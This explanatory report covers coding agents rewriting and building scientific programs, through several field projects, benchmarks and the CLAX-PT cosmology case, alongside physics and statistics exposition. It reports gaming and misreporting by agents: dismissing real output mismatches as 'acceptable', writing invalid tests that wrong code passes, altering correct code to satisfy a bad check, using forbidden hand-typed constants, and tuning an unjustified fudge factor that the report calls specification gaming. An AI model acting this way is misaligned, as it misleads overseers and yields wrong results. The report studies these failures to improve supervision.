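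The comparison with CLASS partly made up for the supervisor's lack of expertise, but the agent took hours to find some bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. For example, it made mistakes with gauge conventions. A gauge is a choice of coordinates for describing small ripples in the universe, and the same ripple has different numerical values in different gauges.

### Implementing given algorithms

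When a team rewrites an existing program to make it faster or easier to maintain, the algorithm is largely settled, and the old program provides a reference. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI published in July 2026, describes eight projects, most of them of this kind. The teams used OpenAI's Codex agent, Claude Code or both.

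| Project | Scope | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry | Move an immunology model to a new neural-network library, changing nearly 10,000 lines | 315 test cases against the old version | Predictions agree within small tolerances |
| rustar-aligner | Rewrite STAR, over 20,000 lines of C and C++, in Rust | Comparison with STAR on 10,000 yeast RNA reads | 99.8 to 99.9% agreement |
| RustQC | Replace 15 quality-control tools with one program | Original tools' output on public data | Equivalent numbers; 15 min instead of 15 h 34 min |
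| HelixForge | Move a tool that inserts mutations into DNA data to graphics processors | Old tool with the same inputs and random seeds | 59.6 times faster; mean error in mutation frequency down from 0.076 to 0.034 |
| hifiasm | Speed up a genome assembler of 178,000 lines | Order of DNA reads in the assembly | 25.1% less time on synthetic data, 14.7% on human data |
| cyvcf2 | Replace the build and release system of a genetics library | Existing tests; human and agent review | Maintainers adopted it |
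| bayesm | Rewrite statistical samplers in Rust, then add two extensions | Averages against the original; later, calibration on simulated data | Rewrite at least 2.31 times faster; both extensions faulty at first |
| HI.SIM | Speed up a simulator of DNA sequencing | Byte-identical output | 30.97% less time |

Each project's team wrote its own account after finishing the work, with no common protocol. Li and colleagues checked the accounts for consistency but did not repeat every test. OpenAI staff carried out or co-wrote three of the eight, and failed projects were unlikely to be included. The report is therefore good evidence of what agents can do and how they go wrong, but it gives no estimate of how often they succeed.

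HI.SIM needed almost no human input after the opening prompt. GPT-5.2 looked for wasted work in the program, such as repeated divisions and many tiny writes to disk, and cut the running time by 23.72 percent. GPT-5.6 later cut the remaining time by 9.5 percent. The agent had two simple criteria, that the output stay identical and that the running time fall. It also wrote the benchmark and the regression tests. Identical output is hard to achieve by accident, but it is guaranteed only for the kinds of input the agent tested.

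A less precise target allowed the agent to make more mistakes. In early attempts on hifiasm, it proposed fewer rounds of error correction and fixed array sizes that suited only the small development dataset. Both changes save time in testing but could damage a real assembly. The developer then gave the agent more detailed instructions and measurements of where the program spent its time, and rejected any version that changed the order of the reads on the synthetic data. On human data, the overlaps the faster program found between reads differed from the original's by only 43 in 10.77 million.

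Better models also made some of this work possible. Sergey Feldman tried to move MHCflurry to the new library in early 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and gave up after a week with one component done. In early 2026, Claude Code and Codex completed the move by taking turns as author and reviewer. Feldman believes the earlier models were the main obstacle, but Nguyen concludes that the design of the supervision did more than the model's capability to make CLAX-PT trustworthy. Perhaps a model has to reach a certain level before good supervision can make much difference.

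### The last stretch

The rewrites mostly worked early on, but progress then slowed. RustQC's first version took days, but getting it to match the original tools took another month. The agent had usually detected the remaining differences but described them as "scientifically valid" or "acceptable". Philip Ewels, who supervised the agent, did not review the code line by line and used automatic comparisons to reject these justifications.

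Progress on rustar-aligner stopped at about 90 percent agreement. An aligner works out where in a genome each short piece of sequence, called a read, came from. The remaining faults interacted, so correcting any one made the test results worse, and the agent kept undoing its own corrections. This can happen if, for example, one line wrongly adds 3 and another wrongly subtracts 3. The total is right, and correcting either line alone makes it wrong. Mishra-Sharma's rule against committing code that breaks a passing test would block the first correction.

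The team got past this by letting the agent add print statements to both STAR and the new program and follow single reads through them. This showed where the two programs diverged, so the agent could correct the faults one at a time, while the team tolerated test results that temporarily got worse. The agent repeatedly wrote "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than", which matters only when two values are equal. It also sometimes copied logic from parts of STAR that are inactive for short reads. Tracing exposed this too, because editing the inactive code changed nothing.

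The final agreement of 99.8 percent covers five properties of each read, including its position. When the team ran rustar-aligner inside a standard analysis pipeline, they found faults outside those five. One fault added 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average quality.

A test can also be wrong. HelixForge inserts known mutations into real sequencing data so that geneticists can check whether their software finds them. An early check reported an imbalance between reads from the two strands of DNA. The way the check sampled the reads caused the imbalance, but the agent changed the program, which was correct. In svb, a data-compression library from the team behind rustar-aligner, the agent wrote simplified, incorrect methods and invalid tests that those methods passed. The developer, James Ferguson, caught these only by reading the code. An agent working to pass a test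 is unlikely to check whether the test is valid, so someone else has to check the test as well as the code.

### Plausible averages in bayesm

bayesm is a package for Bayesian statistics that marketing researchers use to study consumer choice. Its samplers draw thousands of random parameter values, with more plausible values appearing more often, and the spread of the draws expresses the uncertainty. A rewritten sampler will not reproduce the same draws, so the team required each average to lie within 0.25 standard deviations of the original's. GPT-5.2 met this standard in the basic rewrite with fewer than five hours of an engineer's time, and many of the prompts consisted of the word "continue".

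The team then had the agent add another sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the probability to move efficiently. This sampler needs an estimate of how much each parameter varies so that it can take larger steps for parameters that vary more. The agent's function should have returned the approximate variance but returned its reciprocal. In a model of count data, the parameter that varied most therefore moved in the smallest steps. In one run of 4,000 draws, the worst-sampled parameter had an effective sample size of 24, which means the draws held about as much information as 24 independent ones.

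A model of consumer choice had passed its tests despite the same fault, because its parameters all had roughly the same width. When every width estimate is wrong by the same factor, the sampler compensates by adjusting its overall step size. As with the fiducial point in cosmology, the mistake happened to make little difference in the test case.

Another fault, in how the sampler built its path from one draw to the next, biased an estimate of how consumers' preferences vary. The averages gave no warning. In two tests of the choice model, the largest gaps were 0.095 and 0.071 standard deviations, well inside the limit of 0.25. Simulation-based calibration found the fault. This method goes as follows:

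1. Draw a "true" parameter value from the model's prior, the distribution that expresses what is plausible before seeing any data.
2. Simulate data using that value.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data.
4. Record where the true value ranks among the sampler's draws.
5. Repeat many times.

If the sampler is correct, the true value is statistically like one more draw, so every rank is equally likely. With 99 independent draws, each of the 100 possible ranks should occur about 1 percent of the time. If the draws are systematically too high, the true value ranks low too often and the histogram of ranks tilts. A coverage test checks one stated range, such as the 95 percent range, while this method checks all ranges together. The faulty sampler's histogram was clearly tilted. After the correction, the team ran 500 to 1,000 repetitions for each model and found ranks consistent with a uniform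 distribution.

The other extension copied bayesm.HART, an existing package that uses decision trees to relate people's characteristics to their preferences. The first version's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but 11 of the 14 average coefficients were outside the 0.25 limit, and the most important one was off by 1.20 standard deviations. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it can miss a shift. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 are perfectly correlated. The program was also 3.6 times slower than the original because it rebuilt a large matrix at every step.

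The original pulls each coefficient towards zero by an amount that depends on the coefficient's own scale, but the agent's version used one fixed number for all. The team tried tighter and looser values and found that no single value could suit every coefficient. By this report's definition, that is a small architectural misfit, even though the task looked like copying. After the team corrected both faults, the program ran about 2.6 times faster than the original.

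### Writing valid inputs without feedback

The agents in these projects could run their code and try again. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) tested what language models can do in a single reply, without tools or feedback. They asked models to control programs such as MadGraph, which simulates particle collisions and accepts only exact commands. For example, a user must type "t~" for an antitop quark, not "tbar".

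The main experiment gave 42 set-ups of 41 models the same five requests in two ways. When the models wrote the commands themselves, they passed 21 of 210 attempts. When they filled in named fields, such as beam energy, and ordinary software wrote the commands, they passed 159. Across all eight tasks that required commands, 302 of the 306 failures included a mistake in syntax, format or convention, and the other four were purely mistakes of content.

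The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the scoring rejected commands wrapped in formatting marks but ignored the same marks around the fields. When both were treated alike in a subset of 17 models, commands passed 11 times out of 85 and fields passed 72 times. The fields also indicate what to include in an answer. Most of the models were small or old, and none was comparable to the agents that rewrote scientific programs in 2026, so the low scores are weak evidence about the best current models.

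The more durable design lesson is that there is little reason to leave exact syntax to a language model if ordinary software can write it. Correct syntax does not guarantee correct physics, however. A collision at 13,000 GeV needs two beams of 6,500 GeV each, and someone who enters 13,000 for each beam gets a valid simulation at twice the intended energy. A model could also pass one of the five requests, for a Higgs boson with a jet of particles, by writing it correctly, although that request cannot run in the standard set-up of Singh and Vempati's companion system.

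### Reproducing a physics paper

Agents did much worse when they had to work from a published paper with no reference output. In *PRBench*, a preprint from Peking University, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 physics papers from 11 subfields and asked them to write the programs from scratch and reproduce the numerical results. Specialists had first reproduced every result, which confirmed that the tasks were possible. An AI grader scored the agents using the specialists' results and marking schemes, giving 60 percent of the weight to the data and 30 percent to the code.

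The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34 percent overall, with 78 percent for understanding the method, 43 percent for code and 21 percent for data. No agent fully reproduced any paper, which required a run to score above 90 percent on every measure.

Many of the faults resemble the early bugs in CLAX-PT. In a task on ultrashort laser pulses, the agent left out a step that reorders the data before a Fourier transform. This shifted the pulse from time zero to 500 femtoseconds earlier and left the output window almost empty. In a task on the strong nuclear force, the agent read the symbol k as a parameter common in modern software, but the paper used it for something else. An agent might have found such mistakes quickly if it had the correct output to compare against. The agents didn't have it, and they almost never reasoned back from a strange result to its cause and rarely tried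 a simple case with a known answer.

Some failures went beyond transcription errors. In a nuclear structure calculation, one agent replaced equations in which the particles shape the forces acting on them with a simpler equation for a single particle in a fixed field. The total binding energies and nuclear sizes were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV. In another task, the agent's simulation did not work properly, and it generated the figures from decay formulas with constants typed in by hand, which the instructions had forbidden.

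The reference code may not explain the whole difference between these failures and CLAX-PT, because the conditions also differed in other ways. The *PRBench* agents had between 13 minutes and six hours per task and no physicist to help, whereas CLAX-PT took 12 days. The commentator fessus, in *AI Is Bad at Physics*, also objects that GPT-5.3 was not the strongest model available and that the prompts were bare. There seem to be no published *PRBench* scores for newer models, so evidence on whether agents have improved has to come from other tests.

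Agents do much better on two of these benchmarks. CORE-Bench gives an agent a study's code and data and requires it to regenerate the results (*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, 2026). The organisers of Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did very well with Claude Code. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) goes further and has agents write physics simulations for graphics processors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote correct programs for all 50 tasks with one attempt at each, while four other models succeeded on between 52 and 88 percent. Even the two best models never wrote a program at least 5 percent faster than the experts' version.

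Research-level physics remains harder. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* tests physics reasoning with 71 research challenges, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 35.7 percent. The zero in *PRBench* is therefore probably an outdated guide to how well the strongest agents write simulation code. It may be less outdated for papers that omit part of the method, where an agent has to work out what the physics requires.

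## When a program's structure cannot represent the physics

A reference code helps an agent find a wrong number, but it may be little help if the calculation has the wrong structure. In CLAX-PT, the galaxy-clustering program that Nguyen supervised, the agent spent 33 of its 57 sessions adjusting coefficients in a calculation that could not match the reference with any values of those coefficients.

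If the fault is a parameter error, at least one setting of the coefficients passes every test within its tolerance, but if it is an architectural misfit, no setting does. For example, suppose a quantity equals x² but the program computes ax. The test at x = 1 needs a = 1, and the test at x = 2 needs a = 2. Changing a from 1 to 2 corrects the second result but makes the first wrong, and a = 1.5 gets both wrong.

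This pattern, in which each fix improves one output and worsens another, is the usual sign of a misfit between the program's structure and the physics. It is not proof, because the rustar-aligner team saw the same pattern in a program whose structure was sound. One way to tell the cases apart is to work out the coefficient value that each test would need on its own. If the values change steadily with the input, as those of a do here, the coefficient is probably standing in for a dependence that the program lacks.

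A stricter check is available for programs whose outputs depend linearly on their coefficients. The programmer divides each error by its tolerance and uses least squares to find the coefficients that minimize the root-mean-square of these ratios. Coefficients that passed every test would give a root-mean-square of at most 1, so if the minimum is above 1, no amount of tuning will make the program pass them all.

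### Galaxy clustering along and across the line of sight

Astronomers can see a galaxy's direction but usually infer its distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light as the universe expands. The galaxy's own motion also changes the redshift. A nearby galaxy moving towards Earth at 300 kilometres per second appears about 3 megaparsecs/h closer than it is. A map made from redshifts, which cosmologists call a redshift-space map, is therefore distorted only along the line of sight.

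*Infrared Resummation for Biased Tracers in Redshift Space* (Ivanov and Sibiryakov, 2018) describes two main distortions. On large scales, galaxies fall towards dense regions. Those on the near side move away from Earth and look too distant, while those on the far side look too close, so the region appears squashed and clustering looks stronger along the line of sight. On small scales, the random motion of galaxies within a cluster makes it look stretched into a "finger" pointing at the observer.

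The power spectrum in redshift space thus depends on direction as well as on the wavenumber k. Cosmologists describe the direction by μ, the cosine of the angle between a density wave and the line of sight. A wave that varies along the line of sight has μ = 1, and one that varies across it has μ = 0. In the simplest theory, the spectrum of matter is

P(k, μ) = (1 + fμ²)² P(k)

where f is the growth rate, which measures how fast structure is forming. If f = 0.7, the power along the line of sight is 1.7², or 2.89, times the power across it.

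Instead of reporting the spectrum at every angle, cosmologists summarise it in a few multipoles. The monopole is the average over all directions, the quadrupole measures how much stronger the clustering is along the line of sight than across it, and the hexadecapole describes a finer pattern. The formula for each is

P_ℓ(k) = ((2ℓ + 1)/2) ∫ L_ℓ(μ) P(k, μ) dμ, for μ from −1 to 1

where ℓ is 0, 2 or 4, and the weights are L₀ = 1, L₂ = (3μ² − 1)/2 and L₄ = (35μ⁴ − 30μ² + 3)/8. Applied to (1 + fμ²)² with f = 0.7, it gives these coefficients:

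- monopole: 1 + 2f/3 + f²/5 = 1.565
- quadrupole: 4f/3 + 4f²/7 = 1.213
- hexadecapole: 8f²/35 = 0.112

The review *Linear Redshift Distortions* explains that the three coefficients together describe the angular pattern completely. Along the line of sight, for example, all three weights equal 1, so the weighted coefficients add up to 2.89. *Fourier Analysis of Redshift Space Distortions and the Determination of Omega* sets out how astronomers can estimate the growth rate from the ratio of the quadrupole to the monopole.

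*A Practical Computational Method for the Anisotropic Redshift-Space 3-Point Correlation Function* (2017) notes that in this approximation the multipoles differ only by constant factors. The coefficients are the same at every k, so a program can compute P(k) once and multiply it by three stored numbers.

### Damping of the acoustic feature

The wiggles in the power spectrum come from the early sound waves, which made galaxies slightly more likely to be about 110 megaparsecs/h apart. Large-scale flows have since moved galaxies by several megaparsecs, so pairs that began at that distance are now a little closer together or further apart. This blurs the preferred separation, which damps the wiggles but hardly affects the smooth part of the spectrum.

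The blurring is stronger along the line of sight, because the flow that moved a galaxy also shifts its apparent distance. According to Ivanov and Sibiryakov, displacements along the line of sight are effectively 1 + f times as large as those across it. The simple formula then becomes

P(k, μ) = (1 + fμ²)² [P_smooth(k) + e^(−k²σ²(μ)) P_wiggle(k)]

with

σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²] σ₀² − f²μ²(1 − μ²) δσ²

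Here σ₀² is the damping variance without redshift distortions. The square bracket equals 1 across the line of sight and (1 + f)² along it. The term with δσ² is zero in both directions and so small in between that Ivanov and Sibiryakov magnified it a hundredfold to plot it. *Euclid preparation* (2026), a study for the Euclid space telescope, uses the formula without this term.

The variance σ₀² comes from an integral over flows of different sizes:

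σ₀² = (1/6π²) ∫ P_smooth(q) [1 − j₀(qr) + 2j₂(qr)] dq

where r is the preferred separation and j₀ and j₂ are spherical Bessel functions. The square bracket approaches zero when q is small, which corresponds to flows much larger than r. Such a flow carries both galaxies of a pair along together and leaves their separation unchanged. The integral stops at a chosen upper limit because only the long flows cause this kind of blurring.

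### Why fixed coefficients fail

With f = 0.7 again and an illustrative σ₀² of 20 (Mpc/h)², which corresponds to typical displacements of about 4.5 Mpc/h, the damping multiplies the wiggles by e^(−20k²) across the line of sight and by e^(−57.8k²) along it. At k = 0.1 h/Mpc, these factors are 0.82 and 0.56, so the damping multiplies the ratio of the signal along the line of sight to the signal across it by 0.69. At k = 0.2 h/Mpc, the factors are 0.45 and 0.10, and the ratio is multiplied by 0.22.

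Putting the damped wiggles through the multipole formula gives the coefficients that a program would need at each scale:

| Coefficient of the wiggles | No damping | k = 0.1 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopole | 1.565 | 1.094 | 0.405 |
| Quadrupole | 1.213 | 0.543 | −0.106 |
| Hexadecapole | 0.112 | −0.012 | −0.018 |

The quadrupole coefficient has to change sign between k = 0.1 and k = 0.2, so no single stored number can serve at both scales. At k = 0.1, the squashing still makes the wiggles stronger along the line of sight (2.89 × 0.69 is about 2). At k = 0.2, the damping outweighs the squashing (2.89 × 0.22 is about 0.64), and the wiggles are stronger across the line of sight. Tuning the coefficient to 0.543 fixes the result at k = 0.1 but leaves a large error at k = 0.2.

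A damping factor that depends on k but not on direction does not help either. It would change all three multipoles by the same proportion, but the ratio of quadrupole to monopole has to go from 0.78 without damping to 0.50 at k = 0.1 and −0.26 at k = 0.2. The model needs a factor that depends on both k and μ and cannot be written as a function of k times a function of μ.

### What a truncated series can approximate

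A program can get by without the exact exponential if it needs only moderate accuracy. Leaving out the tiny δσ² term, the part of the damping that depends on angle is e^(−aμ²), where a = f(2 + f)σ₀²k², or 37.8k² in the example. It can be expanded as

e^(−aμ²) = 1 − aμ² + a²μ⁴/2 − a³μ⁶/6 + …

Each term is a power of μ², so a program can compute the angular integral of each term in advance. At k = 0.1, the first three terms give 0.693 along the line of sight, about 1 percent above the true value of 0.685. At k = 0.2, they give 0.631 when the true value is 0.220, and it takes eight terms to get within 1 percent. A short series is therefore adequate only on large scales. Even the short series needs coefficients that change with k, because *a* contains k², so a program that stores only constant coefficients cannot represent it.

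Whether a program's structure fits the physics thus depends on the required accuracy and the range of scales. The reference code, CLASS-PT, takes some shortcuts. Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS*, where they tested damping that is the same in every direction. This approximation left spurious wiggles too large to ignore in one class of correction terms. When applied to another class, it changed the full spectrum by no more than about 0.1 percent, and the code uses it for some of those terms.

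Fitting a model to data can also hide an approximation that an oracle test would expose. Cosmological models include counterterms, adjustable terms that represent poorly known small-scale physics. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026) reports that the counterterms typically absorb the error of approximate damping schemes, but that this error causes significant deviations when all the parameters are held fixed. A cosmologist could therefore fit a galaxy survey well with a program that fails a comparison with CLASS-PT. The fit is good enough for some purposes, but it does not show that the program computes the damping correctly.

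### Two routes through the reference code

CLASS-PT contains both structures. Users switch the damping on or off with an option called infrared resummation, the technical name for adding up the effects of long flows. With the option off, the angular dependence is a polynomial in μ², even in the more elaborate corrections. The code has done the angular integrals in advance and stored the results as one set of matrices for each multipole. With the option on, Chudaykin and colleagues describe a longer calculation, which in outline goes as follows:

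1. Compute the smooth and wiggly contributions to each power of μ² separately.
2. Multiply the wiggly contributions by the damping factor, which depends on angle.
3. Add everything up to get the full spectrum P(k, μ).
4. Integrate over angle numerically to get each multipole.

The last step uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which approximates an integral by a weighted sum of the function's values at chosen points. CLASS-PT uses 40 points, but a rough answer needs far fewer. In the example at k = 0.2, weighting the damped angular factor by 4/9 at μ = 0 and by 5/9 at μ = 0.775 gives a sum of 0.403, compared with the exact monopole coefficient of 0.405. The quadrupole needs more points, but the method is the same.

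The longer route adds little computing time. On the laptops of CLASS-PT's developers, a full calculation for galaxies in redshift space took 1.27 seconds with damping and 0.89 seconds without. The method is also standard. *Comparing Compressed and Full-modeling Analyses with FOLPS* (2024) explains that FOLPS, another program for the same purpose, builds the full damped spectrum in k and μ before it integrates over angle.

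### Thirty-three sessions of tuning

Nguyen's agent based the redshift-space part of CLAX-PT on the wrong branch of CLASS-PT, the one without angle-dependent damping. The reference output included the damping. The agent adjusted coefficients over 33 sessions, but the errors stayed between 8 and 86 percent.

The damping alone is unlikely to account for errors that large, because the wiggles make up only a few percent of the spectrum. If they were 5 percent of the smooth part at k = 0.1, a program that used 1.213 where it needed 0.543 would overestimate the total quadrupole by about 2.7 percent. That error is far too large for Nguyen's standard, but far smaller than 86 percent. Part of the explanation may be that a percentage error becomes enormous where the correct value passes through zero, as the hexadecapole does. The agent eventually changed its test for that reason. Other differences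 between the branches, and the tuning itself, may also have contributed.

Nguyen first asked the agent in general terms to reconsider its approach, and it stayed with the branch it had chosen. Nguyen then mentioned a physical concept, anisotropic damping of the acoustic feature, which means damping that differs with direction. In one session the agent redesigned the calculation to assemble P(k, μ) and integrate it numerically over angle. The errors fell to between 1 and 2 percent. (The agent's attempt to remove some of the remaining error produced the tuned number 0.27, which the next section takes up.)

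The agent had access to the answer before Nguyen gave the hint. It had already mapped the CLASS-PT code, including the branch with angle-dependent damping. The published literature also describes the limitation explicitly. Chudaykin and colleagues write that the shortcut with precomputed multipole matrices does not apply when the damping is present, and Ivanov and Sibiryakov point out that angle-dependent damping hinders reducing the correction to a finite series in μ². The hint seems to have given the agent a reason to treat a branch it knew about as the relevant one.

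An agent asked to reconsider its work, without being told what might be wrong, can comply by reviewing its coefficients again. More specific questions might work better without giving away the answer. Nguyen lists structural properties that a physicist would check: whether the result is the same in all directions, whether a dependence is polynomial or exponential, and which variables are coupled. Here, the result varies with direction, the damping is exponential, and k and μ are coupled. Any one of these facts would have cast doubt on a table of constants.

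The failure of the general prompt is the least certain part of the account. Nguyen classified the events from the development log, and a second pass independently reconstructed the classification. In both versions, the redesign followed a physics hint, but only one includes an earlier failed request to reconsider. The session transcripts no longer exist, so the sequence, like the other attributions, rests largely on Nguyen's memory. Nguyen also did not try pointing another agent to the right branch without mentioning physics, which might have worked just as well.

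### Why the progress log did not reveal the stall

The agent kept its log conscientiously during the stall, recording small, methodical steps without contradictions. The log prevents an agent from trying the same coefficient twice, but it does not prevent the agent from trying a different coefficient in the same unworkable structure. A list of failed values may even encourage the agent to try the remaining values in the next session.

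A stall is easier to see in a graph of error against session number than in the entries. For the rewrite of CLASS, Mishra-Sharma had Claude reconstruct a graph of the main outputs' accuracy over the project, with milestones marked. A similar graph for CLAX-PT would have shown more than thirty sessions with no lasting improvement.

Nguyen proposes that a person review the work whenever 5 to 10 sessions pass without steady improvement in the target measure. By Nguyen's estimate, this rule would have brought the redshift-space problem to a physicist at about session 30 instead of session 56, saving nearly half the project's sessions.

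The worst error across all outputs and scales is a safer measure for a stall rule than the error in whichever output the agent is working on. Suppose the quadrupole is off by 10 percent and the hexadecapole by 40 percent, and after the next session the two errors are swapped. The agent can truthfully log a large improvement in the hexadecapole. If the session after that reverses the swap, the agent can log the same improvement in the quadrupole, although the worst error has stayed at 40 percent.

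Nguyen derived the rule from the one case it is meant to explain, and it will sometimes raise false alarms. A strict version would have interrupted the rustar-aligner team while its test results were temporarily getting worse. But a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time, while the missed stall in CLAX-PT took up more than half the sessions. The reviewer also has to know enough to help. A supervisor who knows the science only in outline, as Mishra-Sharma did with CLASS, could spot a stall on a graph but might not be able to identify the missing damping.

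## Right numbers from a wrong mechanism

A program can predict correctly at tested inputs without computing the right thing. To compute the right thing, it must follow steps that the theory supports, so that its answers also hold at untested inputs. A wrong mechanism can also go unnoticed when it affects only quantities that nobody compares, as when a model of a motor gives the right speed and current but creates energy from nothing.

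### The number 0.27

After the redesign of CLAX-PT's redshift-space calculation, seven of its nine spectra passed. Two quadrupoles, one for matter and one for galaxies, were still off by 1 to 2 percent. Nguyen's agent traced the error to the tree-level spectrum, the part of the prediction that comes before the expensive corrections:

P_tree(k) = P_smooth(k) + e^(−Σ²k²) (1 + Σ²k²) P_wiggle(k)

Here Σ² is the damping variance. The bracket restores some of the wiggles that the exponential removes, because the computationally intensive corrections already include part of the damping.

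The agent added a multiplier, α, to this bracket and searched for the best value between 0 and 1. At α = 0.27, the worst error fell below 1 percent in all nine spectra. Every test passed, and the agent committed the change. Nguyen does not say exactly where α enters the bracket, but the natural reading is 1 + αΣ²k², which gives the original formula when α = 1.

The factor 0.27 does not appear in CLASS-PT, and no derivation produces it. The fault was that the tree-level spectrum still used the same damping in every direction, although the redesigned part of the program already used damping that varied with angle. Moving the tree-level calculation into the existing loop over angles took three lines of code, and all nine spectra then passed without a tuned number.

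Nobody could have told from the size of the errors which version was right. In Nguyen's published figures, the correct version's largest errors are 0.89 percent for the quadrupole and 1.43 percent for the hexadecapole. If Nguyen measured both versions the same way, the patched one did slightly better.

The previous section's example, with σ₀² = 20 and f = 0.7, shows why a constant α cannot work in general. At k = 0.1, the correct α for the wiggles in the quadrupole is about 0.21, which happens to be close to the agent's value of 0.27. It rises to about 0.43 if structure grows more slowly, with f = 0.5, and falls to about −0.96 at k = 0.2 with the original f. For the real-space spectra, which have no redshift distortion, α must be 1 in every cosmology. The agent's value is a compromise between these requirements for one set of parameters.

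Nguyen states that the patched program would be wrong at any other cosmology but reports no measurement of the error, which may be small. In the example, using 0.27 where the quadrupole needs 0.43 changes the wiggles by 2.6 percent of their undamped size. If the wiggles are 5 percent of the spectrum, the spectrum changes by 0.13 percent. This could explain why the tests at several cosmologies did not catch the patch.

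Two other checks exposed the problem with the patch, which lasted 50 minutes. Nguyen asked the agent whether α corresponded to anything in the derivation or had been copied from CLASS-PT, and the agent confirmed that it did not and had not. The other check was a limiting-case probe, which sets a parameter to a boundary value to see what it was compensating for. With α = 0, the errors in the real-space spectra rose above 1 percent. That would make sense if those spectra need α = 1, because an error proportional to 1 − α grows by 37 percent when α drops from 0.27 to 0, which is enough to push an error of 0.8 percent over the limit.

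The "no fudge factors" rule was in the agent's instructions from the start. The agent did not report a violation because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing physics formula. Nguyen concludes that the agent followed the letter of the rule but missed its principle. That is generous, since the rule was meant to exclude multipliers chosen to pass a test.

Nguyen calls the patch a case of specification gaming, in which a system improves a measurable stand-in for a goal until the stand-in no longer tracks the goal. This requires no intent to cheat, because a search for the α with the lowest error will return a number whether or not the formula that uses it is right.

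### Patches and free parameters

The theory behind CLAX-PT also has many free parameters, which cosmologists fit to data because the theory does not predict their values. They include counterterms for small-scale physics and bias coefficients, which describe how galaxies trace matter. Nguyen distinguishes these parameters from α = 0.27 because each absorbs a specific physical effect within a controlled approximation, whereas α is a calibration patch, a tuned number that corresponds to nothing in the theory.

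Counterterms are the hard case because their values also look arbitrary and improve the fit. But theory fixes their form before any fitting. The simplest is proportional to k²P(k), and only its size is free. Cosmologists also let a counterterm differ between galaxy samples and carry its uncertainty through to the final result. The agent instead tuned a single value of α to another program's output and wrote it into the code with no uncertainty. In a fair comparison, both programs use the same counterterms, so adjusting them cannot remove a disagreement.

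A legitimate parameter can still become a patch. For example, a counterterm that absorbs the error of a poor damping formula no longer reflects only small-scale physics. Whether a number is a patch therefore depends on its role in a particular calculation as well as on where it came from.

Nguyen also counts a number's absence from the reference code as evidence against it. This is a good rule for copying a program but less useful for improving one, because the reference may contain patches of its own and a better model may need a quantity that the old one lacked.

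### Tuning by climate modellers

People tune models too, and in climate science they can hardly avoid it. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells that are usually tens of kilometres wide or more, so it cannot simulate individual clouds. Instead it uses parameterisations, which are simplified formulas for the combined effect of processes too small for the grid. These formulas contain numbers that nobody knows exactly, and modellers adjust those numbers until, for example, the simulated planet reflects about the right amount of sunlight.

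Errors can cancel in this process. Suppose clouds cover 50 percent of a real region and reflect half the light that hits them, or 25 percent of the region's total. A model with 40 percent cover and a reflectivity of 0.625 gives the same 25 percent. If cloud cover then grows by ten percentage points in both the region and the model, real reflection rises to 30 percent but the model's rises to 31.25 percent. The model matches the current reflection but exaggerates the effect of a change in cloud cover.

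The usual safeguards are to keep each number within the range that measurements or more detailed simulations support, to test the tuned model on observations not used in the tuning, and to examine individual processes as well as the overall score. Examining processes matters because, according to *Understanding Perturbed Parameter Ensemble Sensitivities Using A Contrastive Learning Approach* (2026), a single global error score can favour settings that look closer to observations without revealing whether the physics improved or errors compensated. The paper proposes comparing patterns across regions and seasons, and the joint behaviour of clouds and radiation, then tracing any mismatch to particular cloud types and parameters. These safeguards make compensating errors less likely but cannot rule them out.

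With such precautions, tuning an existing formula is often better than inventing a new one. In *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, Lamb (2026) tested retuned physical schemes, machine-learned schemes and new schemes written by agents against detailed simulations of cloud droplets. The retuned schemes matched or beat many of the machine-learned ones with much less computation. Of 100 schemes that agents wrote unattended, two had a slightly lower error in rain mass than the best retuned scheme on simulations held back for testing.

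### A confident wrong efficiency

Tuning hides what statisticians call model discrepancy, the difference between reality and the best prediction a model can make at any parameter values. In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2015) explains its effects with the example of a simple machine, which O'Hagan and Jenný Brynjarsdóttir had studied at length in a 2014 paper.

The machine turns effort x into work y. Without friction, y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and its true value is 0.65. Friction and other losses grow with effort, so the work actually produced is

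y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

This curve starts with a slope of 0.65 and bends slightly downwards. At x = 4, the machine produces 2.17 units of work instead of the ideal 2.6.

Suppose a scientist who does not know about the losses fits the straight line y = βx to noisy measurements between x = 0.1 and x = 4. The table gives O'Hagan's results, with 95 percent ranges calculated from the standard deviations.

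| Measurements | Estimated efficiency | Standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 0.55 to 0.59 |

None of the ranges contains the true value of 0.65, which is 3 standard deviations from the first estimate and, with more data, more than 6 from the last. As the data increase, the least-squares estimate converges to the integral of x times the true curve, divided by the integral of x², which is about 0.566 over this range instead of 0.65.

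The fitted line, with slope 0.566, is never more than 0.1 from the true curve between x = 0.1 and x = 4, and O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature. It also predicts better than a line whose slope is the true efficiency, which would give 2.6 at x = 4 where the fitted line gives 2.26. So 0.566 is a sensible value for β if β is only a tuning parameter for predictions in this range, but it is wrong as an estimate of the machine's efficiency. The predictions also get worse outside the range. At x = 6 the machine produces 3.0 units and the fitted line gives 3.4.

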